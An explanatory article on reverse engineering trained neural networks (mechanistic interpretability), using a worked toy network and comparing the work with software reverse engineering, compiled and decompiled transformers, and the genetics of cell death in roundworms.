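# Reverse engineering trained neural networks: method, comparisons with software and biology, and uses

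## What does it mean to reverse engineer a trained neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. Its behavior depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Reverse engineering a trained network means working back from those numbers to explain how the network performs its task, in terms a person can follow and test. Researchers who do this usually call their field mechanistic interpretability. They study image classifiers, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and very small networks that they train only for this research.

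Someone who writes a sorting program decides what each line will do, but someone who trains a network decides only its layout, the examples and a measure of error. The network's numbers start out random. The training procedure runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates whether a small increase in each number would raise or lower the error, shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with another batch. Nobody states a method for the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People also tend to train networks for tasks that no known algorithm solves, so, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out, they cannot know in advance which algorithm to look for.

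### A network small enough to read

Take a network with one job. Two sensors each read 1 if they have fired and 0 if they have not, and the network has to say whether exactly one has fired. It has two layers, a layer being a set of units that work side by side on the output of the set before. The first layer contains three neurons. Each neuron multiplies the two readings, a and b, by fixed numbers, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

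- neuron 1 computes a + b
- neuron 2 computes a + b − 1
- neuron 3 computes a

The second layer turns the neurons' outputs into a score for each answer:

- score for "yes" = 2 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2 + 0.5 × neuron 3
- score for "no" = 1 + 0.5 × neuron 3

The multipliers and constants are the weights, or parameters. This network has 17, counting the zeros, and they stay the same for every input. The numbers the neurons produce are activations, which depend on the input. The two scores are logits. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

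| Readings a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Logit for "yes" | Logit for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

Modern language models use a layout called the transformer. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each position. Suppose the sensor readings arrive as two tokens, 1 and then 1, and the network has to give its answer at the second position. Suppose also that the list there has four slots: first reading, second reading, score for "yes", score for "no". It starts as (0, 1, 0, 0), because the second position has only its own reading. An attention head, the component that moves information from one position to another, copies the earlier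 reading into this list by adding (1, 0, 0, 0). The three neurons take the first two slots as input and add (0, 0, 0.5, 1.5). The list is now (1, 1, 0.5, 1.5), and its last two slots are the logits.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes back to it by addition, so at any depth the stream equals the starting list plus everything that heads and neurons have added so far. This helps with reverse engineering because, apart from a rescaling step, the final logits split into a sum of direct contributions, one from each component. Real streams are also harder to interpret than the example because their slots carry no labels, and they run from hundreds of numbers per position in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A real head also computes how much to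 take from each earlier position by comparing the numbers stored there with those at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head reads is separable from what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

### What counts as an explanation

The sensor network has a short explanation. Neuron 1 counts the sensors that have fired, and neuron 2 activates only when both have. The second layer doubles the count, subtracts four if both sensors fired, and outputs "yes" when the result exceeds 1.

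This explanation names the parts, gives each an operation and shows how the operations combine. It leaves out neuron 3, which never alters an answer because it raises both logits equally. It would also leave out small deviations in the weights if training had produced, say, 0.97 and 1.04 where the example has 1. Such an explanation is in task-relevant mechanistic terms. "Mechanistic" has a fairly exact sense here, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosophy of science: a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. "Task-relevant" means that the description keeps only what affects performance on a stated task.

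Which parts of a network are relevant depends on the task. If the sensor network had a third output that reported the first sensor, neuron 3 would become the part that matters most. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that any network has one correct division into parts. They think a researcher should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one level is the real one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which seems to assume that a correct division exists.

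Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, make leaving out detail part of the definition of reverse engineering. Anyone who has a network's weights can already simulate it perfectly, but few would say that this amounts to understanding it. They therefore require a summary that is too short to store the whole system, but faithful enough that someone who has it can name a minimal set of changes that would turn the system's present behaviour into some other desired behaviour. The explanation of the sensor network meets this requirement, because it shows that holding neuron 2 at zero, with no other change, would make the network answer "yes" when at least one sensor has fired.

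Gurushankar and Grover also proved that no general procedure can meet their standard for every system. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that no program can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Meeting the standard may still be possible for particular networks, and the paper works through several small ones where it is.

### Results that fall short of an explanation

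A good deal of research on networks aims at something weaker than reverse engineering, often sensibly, since weaker results take less time and effort. Most evaluation of AI systems consists of running them on test inputs and predicting future behaviour from the scores. Anyone who has seen the table above can predict the sensor network's output on all four possible inputs, but a different network can produce the same four probabilities by another method. Suppose it has two neurons, one computing a − b and the other b − a (again with zero in place of a negative total), a "yes" logit of twice their sum and a "no" logit fixed at 1. This network checks whether the readings differ instead of counting. If a faulty sensor returns 2 and the other returns 1, the counting network gives "yes" a probability of 5%, while the comparing network gives it 73%.

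Trained networks sometimes use methods that their developers would not have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model will score well on any test where many of the photos show anglers holding the fish.

Williams and colleagues warn against separating behaviour from mechanism too sharply. The example supports their warning, since the faulty-sensor test is itself a test of behaviour. Careful experiments on edge cases and breakdowns can rule out candidate algorithms, but choosing the input for this test required knowledge of the two mechanisms.

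Input attribution marks which parts of an input mattered to an output. A saliency map, for instance, estimates how sensitive an image classifier's answer is to each pixel. In the sensor task, attribution marks both readings as important, because flipping either one always flips the answer. This holds for both the counting network and the comparing network, so attribution cannot tell them apart. It may also be unreliable, since Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction and that some give results insensitive to the model's parameters.

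Probing comes closer to reverse engineering because it examines a network's activations. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. A probe for the first sensor's reading would succeed perfectly on neuron 3, whose activation is that reading, yet deleting neuron 3 changes no probability in the table. Sharkey and colleagues conclude more generally that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to suggest hypotheses.

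Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic when it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them. A probe's finding can therefore become mechanistic evidence once someone alters the activations it identified and the behaviour changes as predicted. Meeting this stronger standard takes computing power and researchers' time, and it requires access to activations, which outsiders often lack. Barez and colleagues therefore treat mechanistic analysis as a complement to testing. They think it is most necessary for questions that testing cannot settle, such as whether a model lacks some capability, because tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

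### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, which they consider the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The investigator breaks the object into simpler parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests those hypotheses.

The sensor network was easy to decompose because its neurons made good parts. Neurons in most networks don't, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This may happen because the network stores more features than it has neurons, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. Researchers looking for better parts have built tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as combinations of features from a long list.

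A description of part of a network can explain what activates that part or how its activity affects later parts, and Sharkey and colleagues prefer to have both. For example, neuron 1's outputs of 0, 1 or 2 suggest that it is counting, and its outgoing weights show what the count is used for.

Investigators then validate the description by testing whether it predicts anything new. If neuron 2 signals that both sensors fired, removing it should make the answer wrong for the input 1, 1 and no other, and it does. Investigators can also copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching), rebuild a component by hand from their account of it, or try their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. If a prediction fails, they look for a better account of the same parts or divide the network differently. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has commonly treated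 hypotheses as conclusions.

The review's three steps start from the network's parts and look for the role each one plays. Much other work starts instead from a concept people already have and looks for where the network represents it. This approach can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. For example, the review describes a small transformer trained on modular addition that turned out to use Fourier transforms, which a researcher looking for the carrying of digits would have missed.

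### From automata to circuits

Researchers were trying to reverse engineer trained neural networks before the work had that name. Around 1990, several groups trained recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and store a memory of what came before in a set of activations. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1991) trained theirs on strings of zeros and ones, some belonging to a simple formal language and some not, and then extracted a finite automaton from the result. A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of ones needs two states. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) had the same aim in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural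 Networks*.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe how such extraction works. The researcher groups similar activation patterns into states, so that (0.94, 0.07) and (0.90, 0.11) might count as one state. The researcher then records which state follows which for each input symbol and merges redundant states. Unlike most of their successors, these researchers knew what form the answer would take, because they had chosen languages that a small automaton can recognise.

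Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah and trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that researchers at the AI company OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. The first was *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. Most interpretability work sought simple accounts of a whole network's behaviour, but this group spent thousands of hours studying single neurons and the connections between them, chiefly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits which carry out understandable algorithms, and that similar features and circuits recur across different networks. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at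 its own orientation. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to one of these neurons were arranged in the shape of the curve. At the end of 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the approach to transformers, beginning with toy models of at most two layers that had attention heads but no neuron layers.

The same year, Olah described the long-term goal of this work in a call for research proposals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He was concerned with safety problems that nobody has thought to test for. Engineers catch many of these in ordinary software by reading the code and reasoning about it, and a readable version of a network might let them do the same. As an "aspirational goal", he proposed fully reverse engineering any one modern network. InceptionV1 was then by far the closest, with about 30% of its neurons understood. The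 largest circuit anyone had worked out had roughly 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model of the time. Olah saw full success with one network as a step toward his final aim, a general method for networks of any size. By 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were divided over the goal. Some still sought a complete causal understanding of what models compute, while others prioritized immediate safety interventions and did not think these had to wait for that understanding.

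Researchers have compared this work to software reverse engineering and to biology from early on. Elhage and colleagues liken it to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program, the form that a machine runs. Olah describes a network's parameters as the assembly instructions of a complex program. Olah and colleagues also hoped that close study of neurons and weights might lead to a new science of networks, as the microscope led to a science of cells by revealing them. Molecular biologists trace the pathways by which a cell turns a signal into a response, and they disable genes to learn what each contributes, in organisms that evolved without a designer.

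## How far does the comparison with software hold?

Many organisations depend on programs whose original programmers have left and whose documentation is missing or out of date. They have to work out what such a program does before they can change it safely. *Program Comprehension* (Rugaber, 1995) gives estimates that maintenance takes 50 to 75% of software effort, and repeats Fjeldstad and Hamlen's finding that understanding the existing system takes 47% of the time spent on enhancements and 62% of the time spent on corrections. Security analysts have a harder version of the job, because they usually have only the compiled program, or binary. Some study malicious software, and others look for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

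### How people reverse engineer software

*Achievements and Challenges in Software Reverse Engineering* quotes the usual definition of reverse engineering, which is Chikofsky and Cross's. Reverse engineering means analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. It does not involve changing the program. Design recovery has similar aims but, as Rugaber explains, also uses documentation, comments, variable names and knowledge of the program's field, and concentrates on what the designers decided and why.

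Someone who knows the programming language can see that a line multiplies two numbers, but not that one is a salary and the other a tax rate. Biggerstaff and colleagues used the term "concept assignment problem" for the task of matching human concepts to the code that implements them. Bellay and Gall (1998), who evaluated four reverse engineering tools, say, citing Biggerstaff's work, that tools only partly automate understanding and that recovering a design still takes an engineer's expertise. Rugaber describes a further problem, interleaving, in which one stretch of code serves several purposes at once. Polysemantic neurons present much the same difficulty.

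Engineers combine static analysis, which means studying code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which means running the program and recording what happens. Static analysis is fast and uses few resources, but it can be imprecise where the code's behaviour depends on what is determined only at run time. Dynamic analysis avoids that problem but covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The counterparts for a neural network are studying its weights and studying its activations on particular inputs.

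Wilde and Scully's method for locating a feature in a large program, software reconnaissance, is dynamic. It compares runs that use the feature with runs that don't. Suppose an engineer wants to find the discount feature in a small billing program and records which functions execute in four runs:

| Run | Discount? | Functions executed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary order | Yes | read_order, add_prices, check_code, subtract, print_bill |
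| 2. Order with delivery | Yes | read_order, add_prices, check_code, subtract, add_delivery, print_bill |
| 3. Ordinary order | No | read_order, add_prices, print_bill |
| 4. Order with a refund | No | read_order, add_prices, subtract, print_bill |

Five functions execute in both discount runs. Removing those that also execute in run 3 or run 4 leaves only check_code, so the engineer starts reading there. The method misses subtract, which discounts need but refunds also use. Without run 4, the method would have kept subtract too. The result therefore depends on the choice of runs and may omit relevant code.

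The same procedure works on the sensor network from the previous section if a neuron counts as executed whenever its activation is above zero. Neuron 2 is the only neuron that is active when both sensors have fired and inactive otherwise. But comparing the input 1, 0 with the input 0, 1 singles out neuron 3, which has no effect on the answer. The procedure is harder to apply to large transformers. Every attention head and nearly every neuron adds something on every input, so the set of executed parts hardly changes from run to run. Researchers have to compare the sizes of activations instead, and then intervene, for example by activation patching, to learn which differences matter.

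Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, studied how 16 experienced reverse engineers work. All had at least three years' experience of analysing malware or looking for vulnerabilities. Each picked a program they had recently reverse engineered and recreated the process while an interviewer asked about their decisions. (Three used practice programs because their real work was confidential.)

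The researchers found three phases. In the first, the participants sought an overview. Fifteen of them listed the text strings in the program and its calls to outside functions, and seven ran the program to see what it did. In the second phase, they scanned the promising parts for "beacons", patterns that suggest a purpose. One participant saw the addresses of several well-known websites next to code that tried to connect to them, and inferred that the malware was checking for an internet connection. In the third phase, they tested specific hypotheses, 13 of them by running the code under chosen conditions. One suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish encryption algorithm, so he ran it and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros and compared the results. After finding answers in the third phase, the participants returned to scanning with new questions.

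The participants relied mainly on static analysis in the first two phases and dynamic analysis in the third. They read code line by line only when it was simple or hard to run, and they did not try to understand everything. Sixteen interviews can't establish which of these habits work best, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

### A network's parameters as a program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets out the comparison in a table:

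| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the table to argue that the main difficulty in understanding a network is working out what its variables stand for. A network can receive too many different inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them. The same is true of most programs, but people can understand a program by reading its code, which is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but each weight describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on the meaning of both. Similarly, a reader learns very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x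 and y are.

A reverse engineer must also work out which variables the stored numbers represent. One program might store a rectangle's width w and height h and calculate its area as w × h, which is easy to recognise. Another might store only the sum s = w + h and the difference d = w − h, and calculate the same area as (s² − d²)/4. The second program works just as well, but its formula is hard to understand until the reader realises that width and height are combinations of s and d.

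Programs seldom store things this way, partly because processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to give each quantity its own bytes. Olah thinks something similar often happens in networks. A layer applies its non-linear step (in the sensor network, replacing negative totals with zero) to each neuron separately, so training somewhat favors lining features up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons show that this often fails to happen. Olah therefore thinks finding independently understandable variables is arguably the central task, ahead of finding modules. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory has no coherent variables "seems terrifying".

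The essay is informal by its own description, and its argument depends on the analogy. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, checked the analogy with a software reverse engineer, Itay Yona, and published notes of their call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely try to turn a whole binary back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the goal, and that doing so would waste a great deal of time. He said that experts start from strong expectations about how such programs work, make educated guesses, and look for a little evidence to choose between them, while beginners tend to follow every detail.

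Yona's advice on where to look matches the beacons in Votipka and colleagues' study. Most code contains little floating-point multiplication, for instance, so a block full of it that receives image files is probably decompressing them. To get around Photoshop's serial number check, he suggested making the program pause wherever it can open a pop-up window, entering a wrong number, and seeing which pause comes just before the error message. The functions active at that pause include those involved in the check.

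Nanda based a research plan on this, though he was unsure how well the analogy holds. Researchers would train a small network to show a behaviour they care about, study it thoroughly, extract the telltale patterns, and search a large network for them. A match would be only suggestive evidence. According to the notes, Yona saw a big difference between software and networks: software mostly represents its inputs in standard, well-documented ways, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

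### What networks lack and what they offer

Weights differ from compiled instructions in that every weight does the same thing, which is to multiply one number as part of a sum. Each instruction specifies a particular operation, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program if a value is zero. Programs also branch, so an analyst who cares about one case can skip the code for the others, but a standard transformer performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the text is about.

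Networks also lack module boundaries designed to separate one job from another, whereas a programmer who divides a program into functions usually gives each one a purpose, and often a name. Developers do divide a network into layers and attention heads before training, but training doesn't necessarily put one job in each.

The third thing a trained network lacks is an author's intention. Yona tries to think like the programmer who wrote the code, because a task has many possible solutions and people tend to choose certain ones. Training does not choose in this sense, so the closest substitute is to ask which solutions would have reduced error on the training examples, and which of these solutions training was likely to reach. Researchers know much less about that than programmers know about one another. On the other hand, nobody has tried to hide how an ordinary network works, while malware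 authors often encrypt or scramble their code.

Networks are in some respects much easier to experiment on than ordinary software. A program's behaviour may depend on the clock, files or messages from other computers, but a network's activations depend only on its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses. Researchers can hold all three fixed, so they can record every intermediate number and replay the run exactly, except for small rounding differences on some hardware.

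Researchers can also calculate gradients, the rates at which an output changes as numbers inside the network change. For the sensor network with both sensors on, the gradient of the "yes" logit with respect to neuron 2 is −4, so raising that neuron's activation by 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.4. A single backward pass through a network gives the output's gradient with respect to every activation and weight. Ordinary software has nothing comparable, because changing one bit of an instruction may have no effect or may crash the program. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, though, and can mislead about large ones.

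Finally, networks are easy to edit. Setting a neuron to zero takes one line of code, and the network still produces an answer, whereas a program with a function removed will often stop working altogether. But an answer that barely changes after an edit does not prove that the edited part was unused, because other parts may have made up for its loss.

### What it costs to understand enough

Olah points out that people can often eventually understand even very large binaries, such as operating systems. Weide, Heym and Hollingsworth (1995), however, argued in *Reverse engineering of legacy code exposed* that reverse engineering large legacy systems generally cannot be cost-effective, for two reasons. First, understanding old code well enough to change it safely is intractable in the sense used in the theory of computing, meaning that the work needed grows out of all proportion to the size of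 the system. Second, the effort would not achieve its purpose, which is to produce a rebuilt system that nobody will have to reverse engineer again. Software engineers did not yet know how to build such a system, and would first have to learn to design systems that support modular reasoning.

Modular reasoning means relying on a short statement of what a component does, without looking inside it or at the rest of the program. Otherwise, a reader has to consider how the components might interact. Ten components form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more.

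The first reason carries over to networks, perhaps with more force. Nobody wrote a specification for any attention head, and training corrects only the final output, so a head can come to depend on quirks of any earlier component. An explanation of one part may hold only while the others behave as they did in the researcher's tests. The second reason fits less well, because interpretability researchers do not usually plan to rebuild the network as maintainable software. A related problem is that developers often train a network further after release, which can make an existing explanation out of date.

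The argument rules out less than its conclusion suggests. A problem can be intractable in general while many actual cases are manageable. The judgement about effort also comes from a time when, as Rugaber wrote in the same year, people did most of the work of comprehension by hand. Most importantly, Weide and colleagues wanted enough understanding to change a system safely, and many jobs need less. *Achievements and Challenges in Software Reverse Engineering* counts the repair of date handling before the year 2000 as a success for the field. Engineers used reverse engineering in those repairs mainly to find the code that needed changing and to judge the effects of each change.

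*From Black Box to Blueprint* describes a recent project in which a team without the original source code recovered a specification for one thin slice of a legacy system and checked it with the system's users and administrators. The team estimated that the whole job would take up to 20 people six months. The client gave the work to another firm, so the team never found out whether its method would scale.

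### Networks that people wrote

For a few networks the comparison is literal, because a person wrote a program and turned it into weights. The trading firm Jane Street published one such network as a puzzle. Solvers received the complete network, which returned 0 for almost any text, and had to find out what it was for. Its designers built it so that solvers could not use gradients to work back from the desired output to the right input.

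A university student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so training could not have produced them. He began with the last two layers. For each of 16 bytes, they took a value v from the earlier layers and a fixed number x and calculated

R(v − x − 1) − 2R(v − x) + R(v − x + 1),

where R replaces a negative number with zero. For whole numbers this equals 1 when v = x and 0 otherwise. The last layer added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the network would output 1 only if all the bytes matched. What remained was to find an input that produced those 16 bytes.

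Alex first tried to solve the network as a system of equations. He reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated other neurons, but the solver still didn't finish. He then worked out the range of values each node could take, which let him switch to a different kind of solver. After a day, it had cut the problem to 20,000 variables and could get no further.

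He then considered what function a puzzle designer would use to defeat this approach, and thought of hash functions, which turn a text into a short code that is very hard to reverse. A plot of the layer widths showed a pattern repeated 32 times, which fitted several common hash functions. He fed texts into the network, calculated their hashes with ordinary software, and found that MD5 matched. He found the answer, two English words separated by a space, by hashing pairs of words from a long enough list.

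Static simplification made the network smaller, but Alex solved it by recognising a known algorithm, MD5, and testing the guess against another implementation, as the malware analyst had done with Blowfish. The guess depended on the network having a designer with a purpose. His explanation did not hold for inputs longer than 32 characters, for which the network computed MD5 incorrectly. Alex spent two days tracing the fault to a circuit in the first seven layers that stored the length of the input, and then learned from Jane Street that the fault was unintentional.

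Other researchers write networks to test their tools. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed to match what transformers can do. Some RASP operations change the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

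One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". Given the text "xacx", it first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile a program, Tracr lists its operations and the values each can take. It then translates each operation into neurons or an attention head and arranges these in layers so that each result is ready before another operation uses it. Each variable gets its own slots in the residual stream. For this program the stream has 14 slots, with 12 for the input and two for the marks and the running fraction.

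Because researchers know exactly how a compiled network works, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds the right answer. They can also try to recover the source program from the compiled weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a second network trained to do this on pairs of weights and programs. More than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. But compiled weights are much more orderly than trained ones, which rarely represent each variable separately, so this result is little evidence that the method would work on ordinary networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the gap by converting compiled transformers into ones whose weights have the same statistical distribution as trained weights.

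### Programs recovered from trained networks

The harder test is to recover a program from a network when nobody wrote one. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its memory states into clusters, much as researchers did in the 1990s to extract automata. It then tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers. If, for example, the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the network's updates and writes them in Python.

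In a network trained to add binary numbers, the memory states formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits. MIPS produced a program that goes through the digits in order, combining the carry with the next digit of each number. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two are. This is the column addition that children learn. The researchers also used a proof-checking tool to verify that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the network could not have established.

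MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the other 30 failed at the extraction stage. In some, noise in the memory states caused a few wrong entries in the table of updates. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network seems to have stored continuous quantities, which the method could not represent.

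One example supports Olah's argument about variables. For a network that added the last five numbers it had received, MIPS without its simplifying steps produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198 and 483, with updates such as "next a = −b + c + 190". With those steps, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Both programs describe the same computation, but only the second is easy to understand, because its variables correspond to things a person would name.

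In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extend decompilation to small transformers trained in the normal way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in their own version of RASP, whose variables refer to tokens and positions instead of unlabelled slots. This translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each of the network's rescaling steps. The resulting program is unreadable because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they then remove every part that the output does not depend on and, where possible, replace tables of numbers with simple named operations. They count a decompilation as successful if the short program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

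Two networks that find the most frequent character in a string translated exactly into programs of 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and use the counts as scores. A network that copied strings with no repeated characters yielded another short program. At each position, it records the previous character. To continue the copy after "d", it finds the position in the original where the previous character is "d" and outputs the character there. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models.

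Decompilation succeeded only when the network had learned a procedure that also works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For algorithmic tasks, decompilation succeeded on all eight where the network generalised to the longer inputs and on none of the three where it did not. For formal languages, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where the network generalised and on none of the 3 where it did not.

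Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that fail on longer inputs contain no short program. This is plausible, but decompilation would also fail if a short program existed and the method missed it. Their tasks included several versions of bracket matching that differed only in how deeply the brackets could nest. The method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for 3, because the linear replacement for the rescaling steps did not work in that network. Even when the method succeeds, the program may disagree with its network on up to a tenth of inputs, so it could miss exceptions like the one in the Jane Street network.

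A program of this kind has an advantage over most circuits because it specifies a method for inputs of any length, while researchers usually find circuits for one template or length of input. However, each of these transformers learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. They think it more likely that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and they leave the search for these to future work.

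## How far does the comparison with molecular biology hold?

An organism, like a trained network, has no designer whose intentions an investigator could try to guess. Biologists have still explained many mechanisms, largely by disabling parts and observing what goes wrong. Interpretability researchers now do similar experiments on networks and can make some of the same mistakes as biologists.

### How biologists worked out one pathway

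A molecular pathway is a series of molecules, usually proteins, in which each one switches the next on or off. One well-understood pathway makes cells kill themselves, a process called apoptosis. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is convenient for studying it because its cells develop in nearly the same way in every animal. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 body cells by adulthood, and the same 131 always die.

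From the 1980s, Robert Horvitz and his colleagues collected mutant worms in which this process failed. Geneticists can now disable a chosen gene, which they call a knockout, but Horvitz's group mostly started from random mutations and had to find out which gene each one had damaged. In worms without a working copy of a gene called *ced-3*, nearly all of the 131 cells survive, so the gene is necessary for the deaths. Because a mutant may also carry other, unnoticed damage, the researchers tested this inference by giving mutants a normal copy of *ced-3*, and the cells began to die again.

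Another gene, *ced-9*, has the opposite effect. Without it, many cells that should survive die, and the embryo dies too. To find out how the two genes are related, the researchers bred worms that lacked both.

| Genes missing | Cells that normally die | Cells that normally live |
|---|---|---|
| None | Die | Live |
| *ced-3* | Live | Live |
| *ced-9* | Die | Many die |
| Both | Live | Live |

The double mutants look like worms that lack only *ced-3*. This makes sense if *ced-9* works by restraining *ced-3*, because without *ced-3* there is nothing to restrain. If *ced-3* instead killed cells by switching off *ced-9*, cells without *ced-9* would die whether or not they had *ced-3*.

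The method could not place a third gene, *ced-4*. Losing it has the same effect as losing *ced-3*, so worms that lack both look the same whichever acts first. The researchers instead made cells produce too much of each protein. Extra *ced-3* protein killed cells that had no *ced-4*, but extra *ced-4* protein was much less deadly without *ced-3*. This suggests that *ced-4* acts through *ced-3*.

### The same experiments on a network

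Ablation, such as the removal of neuron 2 from the sensor network, is the counterpart of a knockout.

Activation patching resembles restoring a gene to a mutant. A researcher corrupts a run, perhaps by changing a word in the prompt, then copies in one activation from an uncorrupted run and checks whether the right answer returns. Geneticists restore a gene partly because the mutant may have other damage. An ablation changes exactly what the researcher specified, so patching is more useful for finding which activations are enough to bring the answer back.

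Geneticists use double mutants to work out the order in which genes act, but a network's layers already fix the order in which its components act. Removing two components can still show whether one works through the other. If ablating an attention head changes the answer, but makes no difference once a certain later neuron has been ablated, the head probably acts through that neuron.

Biologists also have names for recurring kinds of wiring. In the early 2000s, Uri Alon and his colleagues studied which genes control which others in the bacterium *E. coli*. The controlling genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Alon's group counted small wiring patterns and compared the counts with those in randomly rewired networks. Patterns that were much more common in the real network than in the random ones became known as network motifs.

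One motif is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and X and Y both control gene Z. Suppose Z needs the proteins from both X and Y, and Y's protein takes five minutes to build up. Z will then stay off if X is active for only two minutes, but will switch on after five if X is active for twenty. The loop filters out brief signals, so a biologist who finds the same wiring elsewhere has a reasonable first guess about what it does.

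Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of motifs when they studied the image classifier InceptionV1. One motif in that network is a family like the one the curve detectors form, and a researcher who understands one member of such a family largely understands the others. Alon's own motifs are harder to apply to neural networks. In many networks, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the number of wiring patterns found depends on how large a weight must be to qualify as a connection. The loop described above also relies on a delay, which has no counterpart in a network that simply computes one layer after another.

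### A radio and a microprocessor

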